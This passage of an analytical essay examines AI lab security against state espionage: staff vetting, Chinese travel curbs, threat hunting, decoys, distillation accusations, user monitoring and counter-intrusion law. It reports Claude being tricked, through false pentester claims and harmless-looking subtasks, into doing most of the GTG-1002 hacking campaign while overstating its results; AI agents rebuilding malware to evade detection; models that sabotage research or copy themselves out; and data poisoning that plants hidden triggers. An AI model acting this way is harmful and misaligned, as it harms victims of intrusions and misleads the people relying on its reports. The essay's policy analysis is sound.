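None of these figures measures how many Chinese citizens work at the leading labs, since a researcher with a degree from Beijing may have become an American citizen. In April 2026, two senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those could access the weights, and which jobs were closed to them. Their letter, published in Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cited a report that China's Ministry of State Security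 targets ethnic Chinese abroad and that people with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure.

If the report is right, the risk comes from those ties rather than from citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Wuhan may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose family has emigrated. A ban on Chinese citizens would also miss American spies with other motives. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets for money, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for Cuba out of conviction.

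The US government came close to a ban in June 2026, using export controls rather than vetting. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

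The rule covered every foreign country, so a Chinese analyst had no particular reason to think it targeted China, though he might still have wondered why the models had suddenly become so sensitive.

Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct. It points to American arms-export rules under which some companies may screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing ties to their nationals or business interests. Most lab staff would need only a simple check of their status and of government lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move the weights would face more scrutiny.

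Individual review is fairer than a ban by nationality and probably catches more spies, but it requires a lab to record each person's contacts, whereas a ban requires only a passport check. Those records can show an intelligence service who Chinese researchers' families and friends are. A ban gives the service almost no information, even though it looks more hostile to a foreign government. Graduated vetting limits the damage if few people reach the top tier. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models.

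A ban might help China by sending skilled researchers home. It would also close off a lawful source of knowledge about American labs, since researchers who move back bring general experience with them even if they keep every secret. As with an air gap, a rival could accept that the ban was defensive and still know less because of it.

### China's limits on its own researchers

Official Chinese comments on how American labs vet their staff are hard to find, so the best clues to how Beijing might see this vetting come from how it treats its own researchers. In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, they feared that travelers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable expertise, or that Washington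 might detain executives as leverage. Officials with these fears would probably be suspicious of an American agency that questions Chinese researchers about their friends, although no source shows them saying so.

The restrictions have since tightened. In May 2026, people familiar with the matter said that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment. Published investment rules, in force since July, also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. In September, China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological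 security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave China, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

These limits are protective in that they keep knowledge in China and researchers away from foreign recruiters. They are enforced inside the country and yield little information about foreigners beyond whom a traveler plans to meet. An American analyst might call them repressive but would have little reason to consider them espionage.

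American and Chinese precautions could reinforce each other. If Beijing decides which families may travel, American investigators have more reason to ask researchers about relatives in China, which in turn gives Beijing more reason to keep those relatives at home.

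## Threat hunting in a lab's own network, in partners' networks and among its users

Some intruders will get into even a lab that vets its staff and seals its network, and automatic alarms will miss some of them. The lab's security team therefore has to search for them, which specialists call threat hunting. Although the term sounds aggressive, it usually means searching the lab's own machines. It can also mean planting decoys for a thief to carry away, studying what customers do with the lab's models, or, when a government does it, sending specialists to search an ally's network. A rival state has little to fear from a search of the lab's own machines, but it has good reasons to dislike some of the other activities.

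### Searching the lab's own machines

An automatic alarm reacts to patterns that somebody has already described, such as the code of a known virus. A capable attacker can check whether the alarms detect his tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently Russian state spies, that had AI agents do this continuously. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Attackers used to spend time and money getting past each new alarm, but they spend much less if they can automate the rebuilding.

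Hunters start instead from a guess about what an intruder would do, then look for the traces. Suppose the head of security in the earlier example guesses that the thief has stolen several engineers' passwords. If she is right, some accounts were active while their owners were elsewhere. Her team compares a month of login records with the building's door records and finds, say, 400 logins to accounts whose owners weren't in the building. Approved remote work accounts for 340 and scheduled programs for 50. The team examines the remaining ten one by one, and two lead to a machine that has sent data to the rented server.

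The team disconnects the machine, copies its memory and disk for study, and changes the stolen passwords. It also writes an automatic alarm for the same trick, so nobody has to hunt for it again. If the search had found nothing, it would have ruled out only an intruder who used passwords this way. The team would then have tested another guess, such as that the intruder had hidden code in a software update.

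Threat hunters may find a careless engineer or one of the lab's own AI models rather than a spy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* classes a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the lab as a form of insider threat. A foreign intelligence service that hears about a hunt therefore can't assume that the lab suspects foreigners.

All this work takes place on computers the lab owns, and the team mostly reads records about the lab's own staff. It learns about a foreign service only from evidence of the break-in, such as the intruder's tools and the address he sent the data to. The service may notice that it has lost its access, but it will find none of the lab's code on its own machines. A cautious lab and an aggressive one would both want to know whether someone had broken in, so the hunt reveals almost nothing about the lab's motives.

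The lab could still misuse what it finds, for example by passing a zero-day from the thief's tools to an intelligence agency, but only after the hunt is over.

### Decoys and files that report back

A security team can avoid much of this searching by setting traps called honeypots, which are computers or accounts that look valuable but have no real use. No employee needs to open one, so almost anyone who does deserves attention, whereas the login search above produced 390 innocent matches.

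A lab could also leave a file of worthless numbers where a thief would expect to find the weights. If the lab caps its outgoing data at 1 megabit per second, as in the earlier example, the thief might spend 12 days copying a compressed fake, giving the lab that long to catch him. He would then need computing power to discover that the file was useless.

These traps stay in the lab, but a tracking file can send a signal from wherever it is opened. In a simple version, the lab writes a fake research memo containing a link to an image on a server the lab controls. When a thief opens the memo on his own computer, his software may fetch the image automatically. The lab's server then records the internet address the request came from, the time, and sometimes the software he used. The trick fails if he opens stolen files on a machine with no internet connection, as a careful intelligence service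 would.

The lab has not broken into anyone's computer, because the thief copied the file to his own computer and his own software made the request. But the record of that request may contain a network address inside a foreign ministry. An analyst there who noticed a document contacting an American server could at first mistake it for spyware, since spyware also contacts its operator's server.

He could settle the matter by examining the file. An image link can reveal that somebody opened the memo, but it can't search his disk or delete anything. If the lab had hidden a program in the file that ran on his computer, that would have been counter-intrusion, whatever the lab called the file. The owner of a tracking file could quickly replace the link with such a program, so the ministry would have reason to examine the next file too.

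A tracking file can also mislead its owner, because the address it reports may belong to a machine the thief has hijacked or to a journalist who received the memo from someone else. The address can give investigators a lead, but it is poor grounds for an accusation and even worse grounds for retaliation.

AI labs can also use decoys that damage any model trained on them, rather than decoys that track copies. Lohn told the US commission that code leaked from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 contained a routine for poisoning the models of anyone who tried to copy the company's product. He assumed that Chinese readers of the leak had noticed the routine.

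Like Jervis's anti-aircraft missile, a poisoned answer harms only those who come to it, but its effects can persist in the model they train on it. Lohn also cited research in which just 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. A Chinese developer who found spoiled data in his training set could work out that Anthropic wanted the copy to fail, but he would find it harder to rule out that some of the data was meant to let someone manipulate the copy later. There is no evidence that Anthropic planted such triggers, but the developer would probably worry about them anyway, especially if the Chinese army used his model.

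### Hunting on a partner's network

US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, runs what it calls "hunt forward" missions. A team from its Cyber National Mission Force travels to another country with its government's agreement and searches the host's networks for intruders. MeriTalk (2024) reported that the force has worked in Lithuania, Latvia, Albania, Canada and Zambia, among other countries. SecurityWeek and *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), by the command's head, give later counts.

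| Date of the count | Missions | Host countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 5 that year | – | MeriTalk |
| May 2022 | 28 since 2018 | – | SecurityWeek |
| Late 2023 | 55 since 2018 | 27 | SecurityWeek |
| September 2024 | More than 60 since 2018, with about 25 done or planned for 2024 | 28 | MeriTalk |
| June 2026 | More than 100 "in recent years", including more than two dozen in 2025 | More than 30 | Rudd |

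The teams collect the malware they find and learn how its owners work. This helps the United States because hackers who break into a Latvian ministry may later use the same tools on an American agency. The command also publishes some of what it finds. SecurityWeek quoted General Haugh, Rudd's predecessor, as testifying that the missions had led to the release of more than 90 malware samples. Once a sample is public, security companies can program their products to detect it, and its owner has to build something new.

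The host has agreed to the search, so the mission is not an intrusion into the host's network. The team also doesn't need to enter the computers of the state whose hackers it is looking for. That state has no right to stay in a Latvian ministry's network, and removing its hackers from there doesn't invade anything the state owns.

The state still loses something it values, as the command intends. Rudd wrote that the missions constrain adversaries' freedom of maneuver and that publishing samples frustrates authoritarian regimes' military and intelligence operations. A Russian or Chinese officer could accept that a particular mission protects Latvia and still regard it as part of a campaign against his own service.

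He would also notice who carries it out. Cyber Command completed more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), and it supports both offensive and defensive operations. If the two counts use the word "mission" in the same way, two dozen hunts are about 0.3% of the total. Rudd also runs the NSA. In the same statement, he praised his staff's part in a military operation in Venezuela and listed hunt forward missions among the ways they support American forces in the region. Analysts in Moscow or Beijing would be unlikely to see the hunters as a separate, purely protective service.

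They can see only part of what happens. The command publishes totals, some host countries and some malware, but SecurityWeek noted that it has shared little else. A rival can't tell whether a departing team left anything on the host's network. The host is better placed to check, and could refuse the next visit if it didn't trust the Americans. But this doesn't reassure a rival who also distrusts the host.

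A lab could need a similar search if it ran its models in rented data centers abroad. If it sent its own staff under the rental contract, a foreign observer would see a company inspecting equipment it pays for. If the host government invited Cyber Command to do the same work, the observer would see American military hackers in a third country's data center, even though the logs, machines and methods might be identical. The military would probably provide better threat hunters, but using them would make the lab look like part of the military.

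Hunts in a company's own network can also lead to military operations. Rudd described a voluntary program, UNDERADVISEMENT, through which Cyber Command exchanges information with more than a hundred companies. He said its purposes are to help companies defend themselves and to improve the command's ability to act against the attackers. If a foreign intelligence service discovers that an AI lab has been hunting in the lab's own network, it can't easily rule out that the lab belongs to the program.

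### GTG-1002

AI labs can also hunt for threats in the conversations between their models and users, a source few other companies have. Customers' requests to a model such as Claude usually pass through servers the lab controls or rents. Automatic filters look for signs of misuse, and investigators study the most suspicious accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. OpenAI began publishing findings of this kind in February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had cut off accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

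Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' networks. The operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

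Claude searched the targets for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while the operators approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

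Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It informed the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organizations.

Anthropic's account of what the group did is fairly credible, because the company could read the requests on its own servers. Its claim that the Chinese state sponsored the group is harder to assess, since it published no evidence for it. Anthropic described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, which might suggest a state, but in its September 2026 report it wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack, because AI gives lone criminals abilities that once required a large team. Lohn accepted that the attacker was Chinese but saw nothing sophisticated in the attacks, which relied on "the same boring old tools". Anthropic may have kept better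 evidence private, but outsiders have to take its word. The 2025 report contains no response from Beijing.

The case also bears on Buchanan's argument that good defense requires intrusion. To learn about Chinese hackers' tools and future targets, the NSA broke into five of their computers. Anthropic learned the same kinds of things about GTG-1002 from what the hackers sent to its own servers. It later did the same with the apparently Russian group, identifying much of the group's malware and more than 20 organizations it had attacked or planned to attack. A lab sees only what attackers do with its own models, and they can switch to a competitor's or run a free model privately. But while they remain customers, the lab's government has less need to break into their computers.

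### The accusations of copying

Much of the foreign activity that labs have reported since then is distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so a lab that sells access to its models can't prevent it with an air gap.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of carrying out such attacks through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. OpenAI accused Chinese firms too, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Lohn testified that Google's parent company had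 done the same.

Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic gave technical details to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

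By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers. It published figures for five of them. Those figures cover periods of different lengths, and the daily averages below are calculated from them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
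| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which Anthropic said had set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. These methods are harder to detect because the people asking the questions may be ordinary users who don't know that anyone is saving the answers.

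In their joint warning of September 8, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies that, according to MeriTalk, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Five of the six also appear on Anthropic's list, which gives the accusations some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the labs. The agencies also said the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026), which is weaker than saying Beijing ordered it.

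Chinese officials rejected the charges each time. After a White House memo in April, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula. When Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public in June, Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who saw an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from China. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

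The fullest reply came from China's Commerce Ministry on September 9, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies distill Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese AI companies, but also offered to discuss AI in the planned talks between the two governments. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that the ministry didn't address the allegations against particular companies.

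The charge of double standards has some substance. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data. But Moonshot released that model for others to download, whereas Anthropic forbids what it accuses Moonshot of doing. Anthropic also says the resellers used stolen cards and false identities.

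The ministry's legal point is stronger. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. The resellers' payment fraud would be a crime in most places, but that doesn't make the copying itself theft.

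The ministry complained about monopoly, unfair terms of service, and security agencies that tie certain companies' interests to national security, but it did not accuse Anthropic of spying on Chinese users. This is weak evidence that Beijing sees user monitoring more as a commercial weapon than as an intelligence operation. However, the ministry was responding to the agencies' warning, not to Anthropic's own report, which contained details that a security ministry would find much more disturbing.

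### When customers' questions become intelligence

According to Anthropic, Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army. The user had loaded footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.

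DeepSeek forwarded requests in the same way. The requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database, sent by a technician who handled data for an agency associated with the Defense Ministry, and the plans and organization of a Chinese company's main AI program. An intelligence officer might have spent years trying to get any of these.

Anthropic had not gone looking for these requests, which DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent without telling their customers. It had to read some of them to understand that the two companies were forwarding other people's traffic, and it could then block the forwarding accounts. It didn't need to know what the army was watching in Chengdu to block them, but its investigators learned this from reading one of the requests.

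Anthropic's report also describes a search that began with the users' identity. To find out whether anyone was using Claude for biological weapons, its staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. They found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The reason for the search was sound, but it still produced a partial list of what rival governments' scientists were working on. The company wrote that AI providers will continue to see things about real-world AI use that even governments can't.

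Some of that information concerns weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools, aimed at Taiwan, for suppressing air defenses. An American defense official would want to know about these tools whether or not the information helped Anthropic protect its models.

A Chinese analyst can also read about Anthropic's goals in *2028* (2026), its essay on competition with China. The essay calls the copying "systematic industrial espionage", argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI, and asks policymakers to make it easier for labs to share threat intelligence with the US government. Anthropic gives defensive reasons, chiefly fear of what an authoritarian government would do with the best AI, and says it supports safety talks with Chinese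 experts. In Glaser's terms, its motive could be fear rather than greed. But Anthropic will have trouble convincing Beijing that it only wants to protect its property, because it wants the United States to stay ahead of China, reads the traffic of Chinese institutions and shares some of its findings with American authorities.

Lohn recommended strengthening the connection by having the labs send threat intelligence to the NSA's centers for AI security and for cooperation with companies, partly "to inform government operations". That would help the government catch thieves, but a question that a user types in Chengdu could also end up guiding an NSA operation. An agency with a copy of the data could switch from using it for defense to using it for espionage almost immediately. If it had the passwords to the Russian database, it would only need to log in. Anthropic says it shared intelligence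 with the authorities where appropriate, but doesn't say whether it shared the passwords.

A lab can stop much of the copying without learning so much about the people behind it. In October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new defenses had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The defenses included a filter that recognizes extraction attempts and rules that stop new accounts from tampering with earlier parts of a conversation. The company sometimes banned accounts in less than two hours. Such filters have to examine what users write, but they work the same way wherever the copier is. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it admitted that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defenses.

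Identifying who is behind the accounts also has a protective use. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set. A lab that knows both sets belong to one company can close them together. Once it has made the connection, the lab doesn't necessarily have to keep the contents of the conversations or share them with anyone.

### Which kinds of hunting look offensive

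People who say threat hunting looks offensive are right about some of these activities, but the reason differs in each case. The table applies the four questions from the discussion of Jervis, and the answers are matters of judgement.

| Activity | Where it acts | What else it collects | What a rival can see | How quickly it could serve espionage or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the lab's own machines | Inside the lab | Staff habits, the thief's tools | That his access has gone | Slowly, apart from any captured tools |
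| Honeypots | Inside the lab | The thief's methods | Little, if they work | Slowly |
| Tracking files | Wherever the thief opens them | His address and software | The whole file, if he examines it | Quickly, if the lab adds a program |
| Hunt forward | On the host's network | The host's data, other states' malware | Published totals, some hosts and samples | Quickly, because the same command carries out attacks |
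| Analyzing users | On servers the lab controls or rents | Foreign users' plans, research and passwords | What the lab publishes | Almost at once for espionage |

The claim that threat hunting is aggressive fails for searches of the lab's own machines, which is what security staff usually mean by the term. A government that called such a search aggressive would be claiming a right to stay in a network it had broken into. In hunt forward operations, a rival has more reason to worry about who is hunting than about the hunt itself. A civilian agency that never attacked anyone would be much less alarming if it did the same work for the same host, even though the rival's spies would still lose their access.

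The analysis of users is the hardest to judge, because its location is misleading. The lab does it on its own side of the border, yet it can reveal more about a foreign state than a tracking file that sends data from inside one of that state's ministries. It isn't offensive, since it gives the lab no means of damaging anything abroad, but "intelligence-gathering" is often an accurate description, even if the lab's purpose is protective.

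A government can keep its secrets out of an American lab's records by telling its officials not to use American models. That instruction wouldn't have helped the user with the footage from Chengdu, because the user thought the model was Chinese.

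## Intrusions into the attacker's own systems

The head of security can search her own network to find out how the thief got in, but she probably can't learn there who he is or what he has done with the data. That information is on the rented server abroad and the computers of whoever rented it. Breaking into those machines is called counter-intrusion, and it is the only form of protection that uses a thief's own methods. It ranges from quietly watching a server to destroying files, and some of these acts threaten a rival more than others.

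The popular term "active defense" is too ambiguous to capture these differences. Kello notes that Buchanan, like most security specialists, uses it for energetic measures inside the defender's own network, but Kello uses it for action on the computers of an adversary or a neutral party. A government that announced a policy of active defense could mean either.

### From watching to deleting

Attackers sometimes work through a hijacked server rather than a rented one, and its owner may be an unaware university or small firm. An agency that watches such a server can see where the attacker connects from, when he works and whose data he is moving, and can then warn his other victims. But it can also read the owner's files and the secrets the attacker has stolen from everyone else. The NSA obtained stolen United Nations documents this way.

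The agency therefore intrudes on a bystander, often in a third country, before it reaches the thief. The thief's government has less reason to object, because it does not own the server. If the thief rents the server, the agency may not need to break in, since the police can ask the hosting company for its records.

An agency that enters the attacker's own machines can learn much more. The NSA got tools and lists of future targets from BYZANTINE CANDOR's computers. A defender may also find out who the attacker is, which a lab can seldom prove from its own records. When Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for the GTG-1002 campaign, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the report but decried "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

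The same access lets the agency read a foreign service's unrelated secrets and study its network for a later attack. The US presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, August 2026) defines a "cyber surveillance operation" as unauthorized access with the "primary purpose" of secretly collecting information, including information for later attacks. The definition allows some manipulation and temporary disruption. It could cover both an operation to protect a lab and one to prepare an attack.

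Once inside the thief's network, a defender can also cut connections or shut machines down. This might stop a theft halfway and at least delays the thief. But the thief can set up new machines, and once he notices the intruder, he will try to lock him out. Disrupting the current attack therefore leaves the defender unable to see the next one. The thief's government also learns that the intruder is willing to do damage, and it may not know which other computers the intruder can reach.

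Deleting the stolen data, which seems the most natural remedy, works only if the agency finds every copy. Suppose the thief keeps three copies of the weights, and the agency has an 80% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. The chance of deleting all three is only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With five copies, it falls to about a third, and if one of them is on a drive in a safe, it falls to almost nothing.

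Deletion is therefore most useful while the file is still on the rented server. If the lab caps its outgoing data, the thief may need days to assemble a complete copy there. The hosting company might also agree to erase the file, so nobody would have to break in.

Under the White House definitions, deleting weights from a thief's computer would be a "cyber effects operation", the category that covers disruption and destruction. Someone who can delete one file can often delete or change others. Changes are especially worrying for an AI developer because nobody can find a few altered weights among billions by reading them. A foreign service that lost the stolen weights would have to wonder whether the intruder had also tampered with its own country's models.

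### The Dutch watch on Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow. They had found the workplace of Cozy Bear, a group that had attacked governments and companies around the world since 2010. De Volkskrant made the story public in January 2018 in *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources.

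About ten people usually worked in the room. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera in the hallway, photographed every visitor and compared the photos with those of known Russian spies. They concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group. The Kremlin denied any government involvement, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Spies Exposed Russian Hackers in U.S. Election Meddling* (2018).

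In November 2014, the Dutch saw the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. The NSA opened a direct line to AIVD headquarters, and the Dutch told the Americans where to find the servers the Russians used to control their malicious code. For 24 hours, American defenders cut off the servers, and the Russians tried again each time. The defenders eventually drove the Russians out, but the Russians had already used their access to trick a White House employee into giving away his password, and they went on to read some of President Obama's email.

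The Dutch case is better evidence for Buchanan's argument than BYZANTINE CANDOR because it connects a particular intrusion to a successful defense. It also shows how limited the benefit can be. When Cozy Bear broke into the Democratic Party's systems the following year, the Dutch were watching and again alerted the Americans, who took months to understand the warning.

The Dutch learned much that had nothing to do with protecting networks. Photographs of the people who visited Cozy Bear, for example, are very useful for catching spies. The Dutch also collected intelligence for years on the interests of senior Russian security officials. They used their access to bargain with the Americans, who gave them knowledge, technology and intelligence in return. This probably included what the NSA had learned by hacking the phones of Russian intelligence officers.

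The AIVD team had permission to attack hostile networks as well as to enter them. De Volkskrant reports no damage to Cozy Bear's computers, but if a Russian technician had discovered the team, the technician could not have known that it would only watch. Nothing in the account suggests that the Russians noticed at the time. The Dutch lost their access after between one and two and a half years. Even a new firewall can end such an operation.

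American officials later told reporters that a "western ally" had seen the Russians at work, which infuriated the Dutch because it exposed their methods. A lab's government would face the same problem if it found proof of who had stolen the weights. If it were accused of having no evidence, it could respond only by revealing that it had been inside the thief's computers.

### Who may break in

The head of security may not break into the attacker's systems herself. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bars even theft victims from accessing computers without authorization, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that the law exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and certain other government bodies. The exemption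 doesn't apply abroad, where most countries have their own laws against break-ins.

Governments give themselves much more freedom. Buchanan pointed out in 2017 that they can even hack first, searching a potential adversary's networks for operations still in preparation. In 2018 the US Department of Defense adopted a similar idea, called "defend forward", under which it would disrupt or halt hostile cyber activity at its source, including activity short of armed conflict. This approach includes hunt forward missions, which need the host's invitation, but it also covers uninvited operations on other networks.

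Under this doctrine, American defenders intrude as a matter of policy, so a foreign analyst who knows the doctrine has less reason to treat an American intrusion as a sign of aggression. But he also knows that the defenders may disrupt what they find.

The U.S. government has since begun to involve private companies. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. According to Lawfare, private companies would play a larger role under the strategy in offensive operations against adversaries, including foreign militaries and intelligence services.

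The narrower August memorandum directs the government to let vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and they may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to a use of force under international law. They can also require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum gave officials until October 11 to write the detailed procedures.

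These companies may not target a group that is part of a foreign government or wholly operated under its direction. The suspected thief in the example could still be a target, even though this rule seems to exclude them. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and the head of security can't prove whom the thief works for. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists economic espionage among the crimes such groups commonly commit, so the theft of weights could qualify.

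A contractor that hacks for China's Ministry of State Security but also steals for itself is arguably not "wholly" under the ministry's direction. An American company could therefore end up with official approval to enter the computers of people who were working for Chinese intelligence at the time. This is an inference from the memorandum's wording, which officials may interpret more cautiously.

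A lab could set off an operation without joining the program. Participating companies may make commercial agreements to receive threat information from other businesses, and can use it to propose targets. The head of security could share the address of the rented server under such an agreement. Cooley advises companies to find out first how their data and names might be used in an operation.

The companies act on the government's behalf and under its supervision, so a foreign government that caught one would be right to hold Washington responsible, though it might have trouble telling what Washington intended. American courts may also have trouble deciding whether the companies broke the hacking law, because it isn't clear whether the government's exemption covers them.

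Some members of Congress want to go further and revive letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships raid an enemy's shipping. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in August 2025 under which even state-supported hacking groups could be targets, according to heise online's *Cyber pirates*. Congress had not acted on it by early March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* described fears that private hackers would harm innocent people and disrupt investigations.

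Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced another such bill in July 2026. Lee wants "digital privateers" to raid foreign adversaries as well as criminals, according to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). If Congress passed the bill, a foreign intelligence service would have reason to suspect any American company with skilled hackers, including AI labs that never applied for a license.

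### How the thief's government would see four responses

Suppose the thief does work for a foreign intelligence service and has moved the weights from the rented server to his office. The head of security can respond within the law, or she can ask her government for one of three kinds of counter-intrusion. The last column of the table is a judgement, because no government has said how it would react to these cases.

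| Response | Whose computers it involves | What the service might notice | What its government would probably think |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab shuts the thief out and reports the server to the hosting company | The lab's, and the company's with its consent | He has lost his access and his server | The lab is protecting itself |
| An agency secretly watches the rented server | The hosting company's | Probably nothing | Ordinary spying, mostly the host country's problem |
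| An agency enters the service's own machines | The service's | Foreign code, if it looks hard enough | Espionage, or preparation for an attack |
| An agency deletes the weights from those machines | The service's | A missing file, and proof that someone got in | Sabotage, though with an obvious purpose |

The deletion does the most harm, but it is also the strongest evidence of why the intruder came. The analyst from an earlier example thinks that only one American intrusion in ten is meant to protect American networks, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose he also believes that a protective intruder has a 40% chance of deleting the stolen weights and leaving everything else alone, while any other intruder has only a 2% chance of doing so because it would rather stay hidden. The deletion then multiplies the odds by 20, making them 20 to 9, so he should now think it 69% likely that the intruder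 came to protect the weights.

If the agency had only watched, and he had found its code, he would not have had that clue. A government that worries mainly about an intruder's motives might therefore prefer the deletion, while one that worries about what an intruder can do to it would prefer that the agency only watch. If Buchanan is right, most governments worry about what an intruder can do.

Even the clearest deletion doesn't show whether the American government acted out of fear or greed, because a government that wanted to dominate others with AI would be just as eager to destroy a rival's copy. If the agency also damaged the rival's own models by mistake, the rival might conclude that the sabotage campaign Hendrycks and colleagues predicted had begun.

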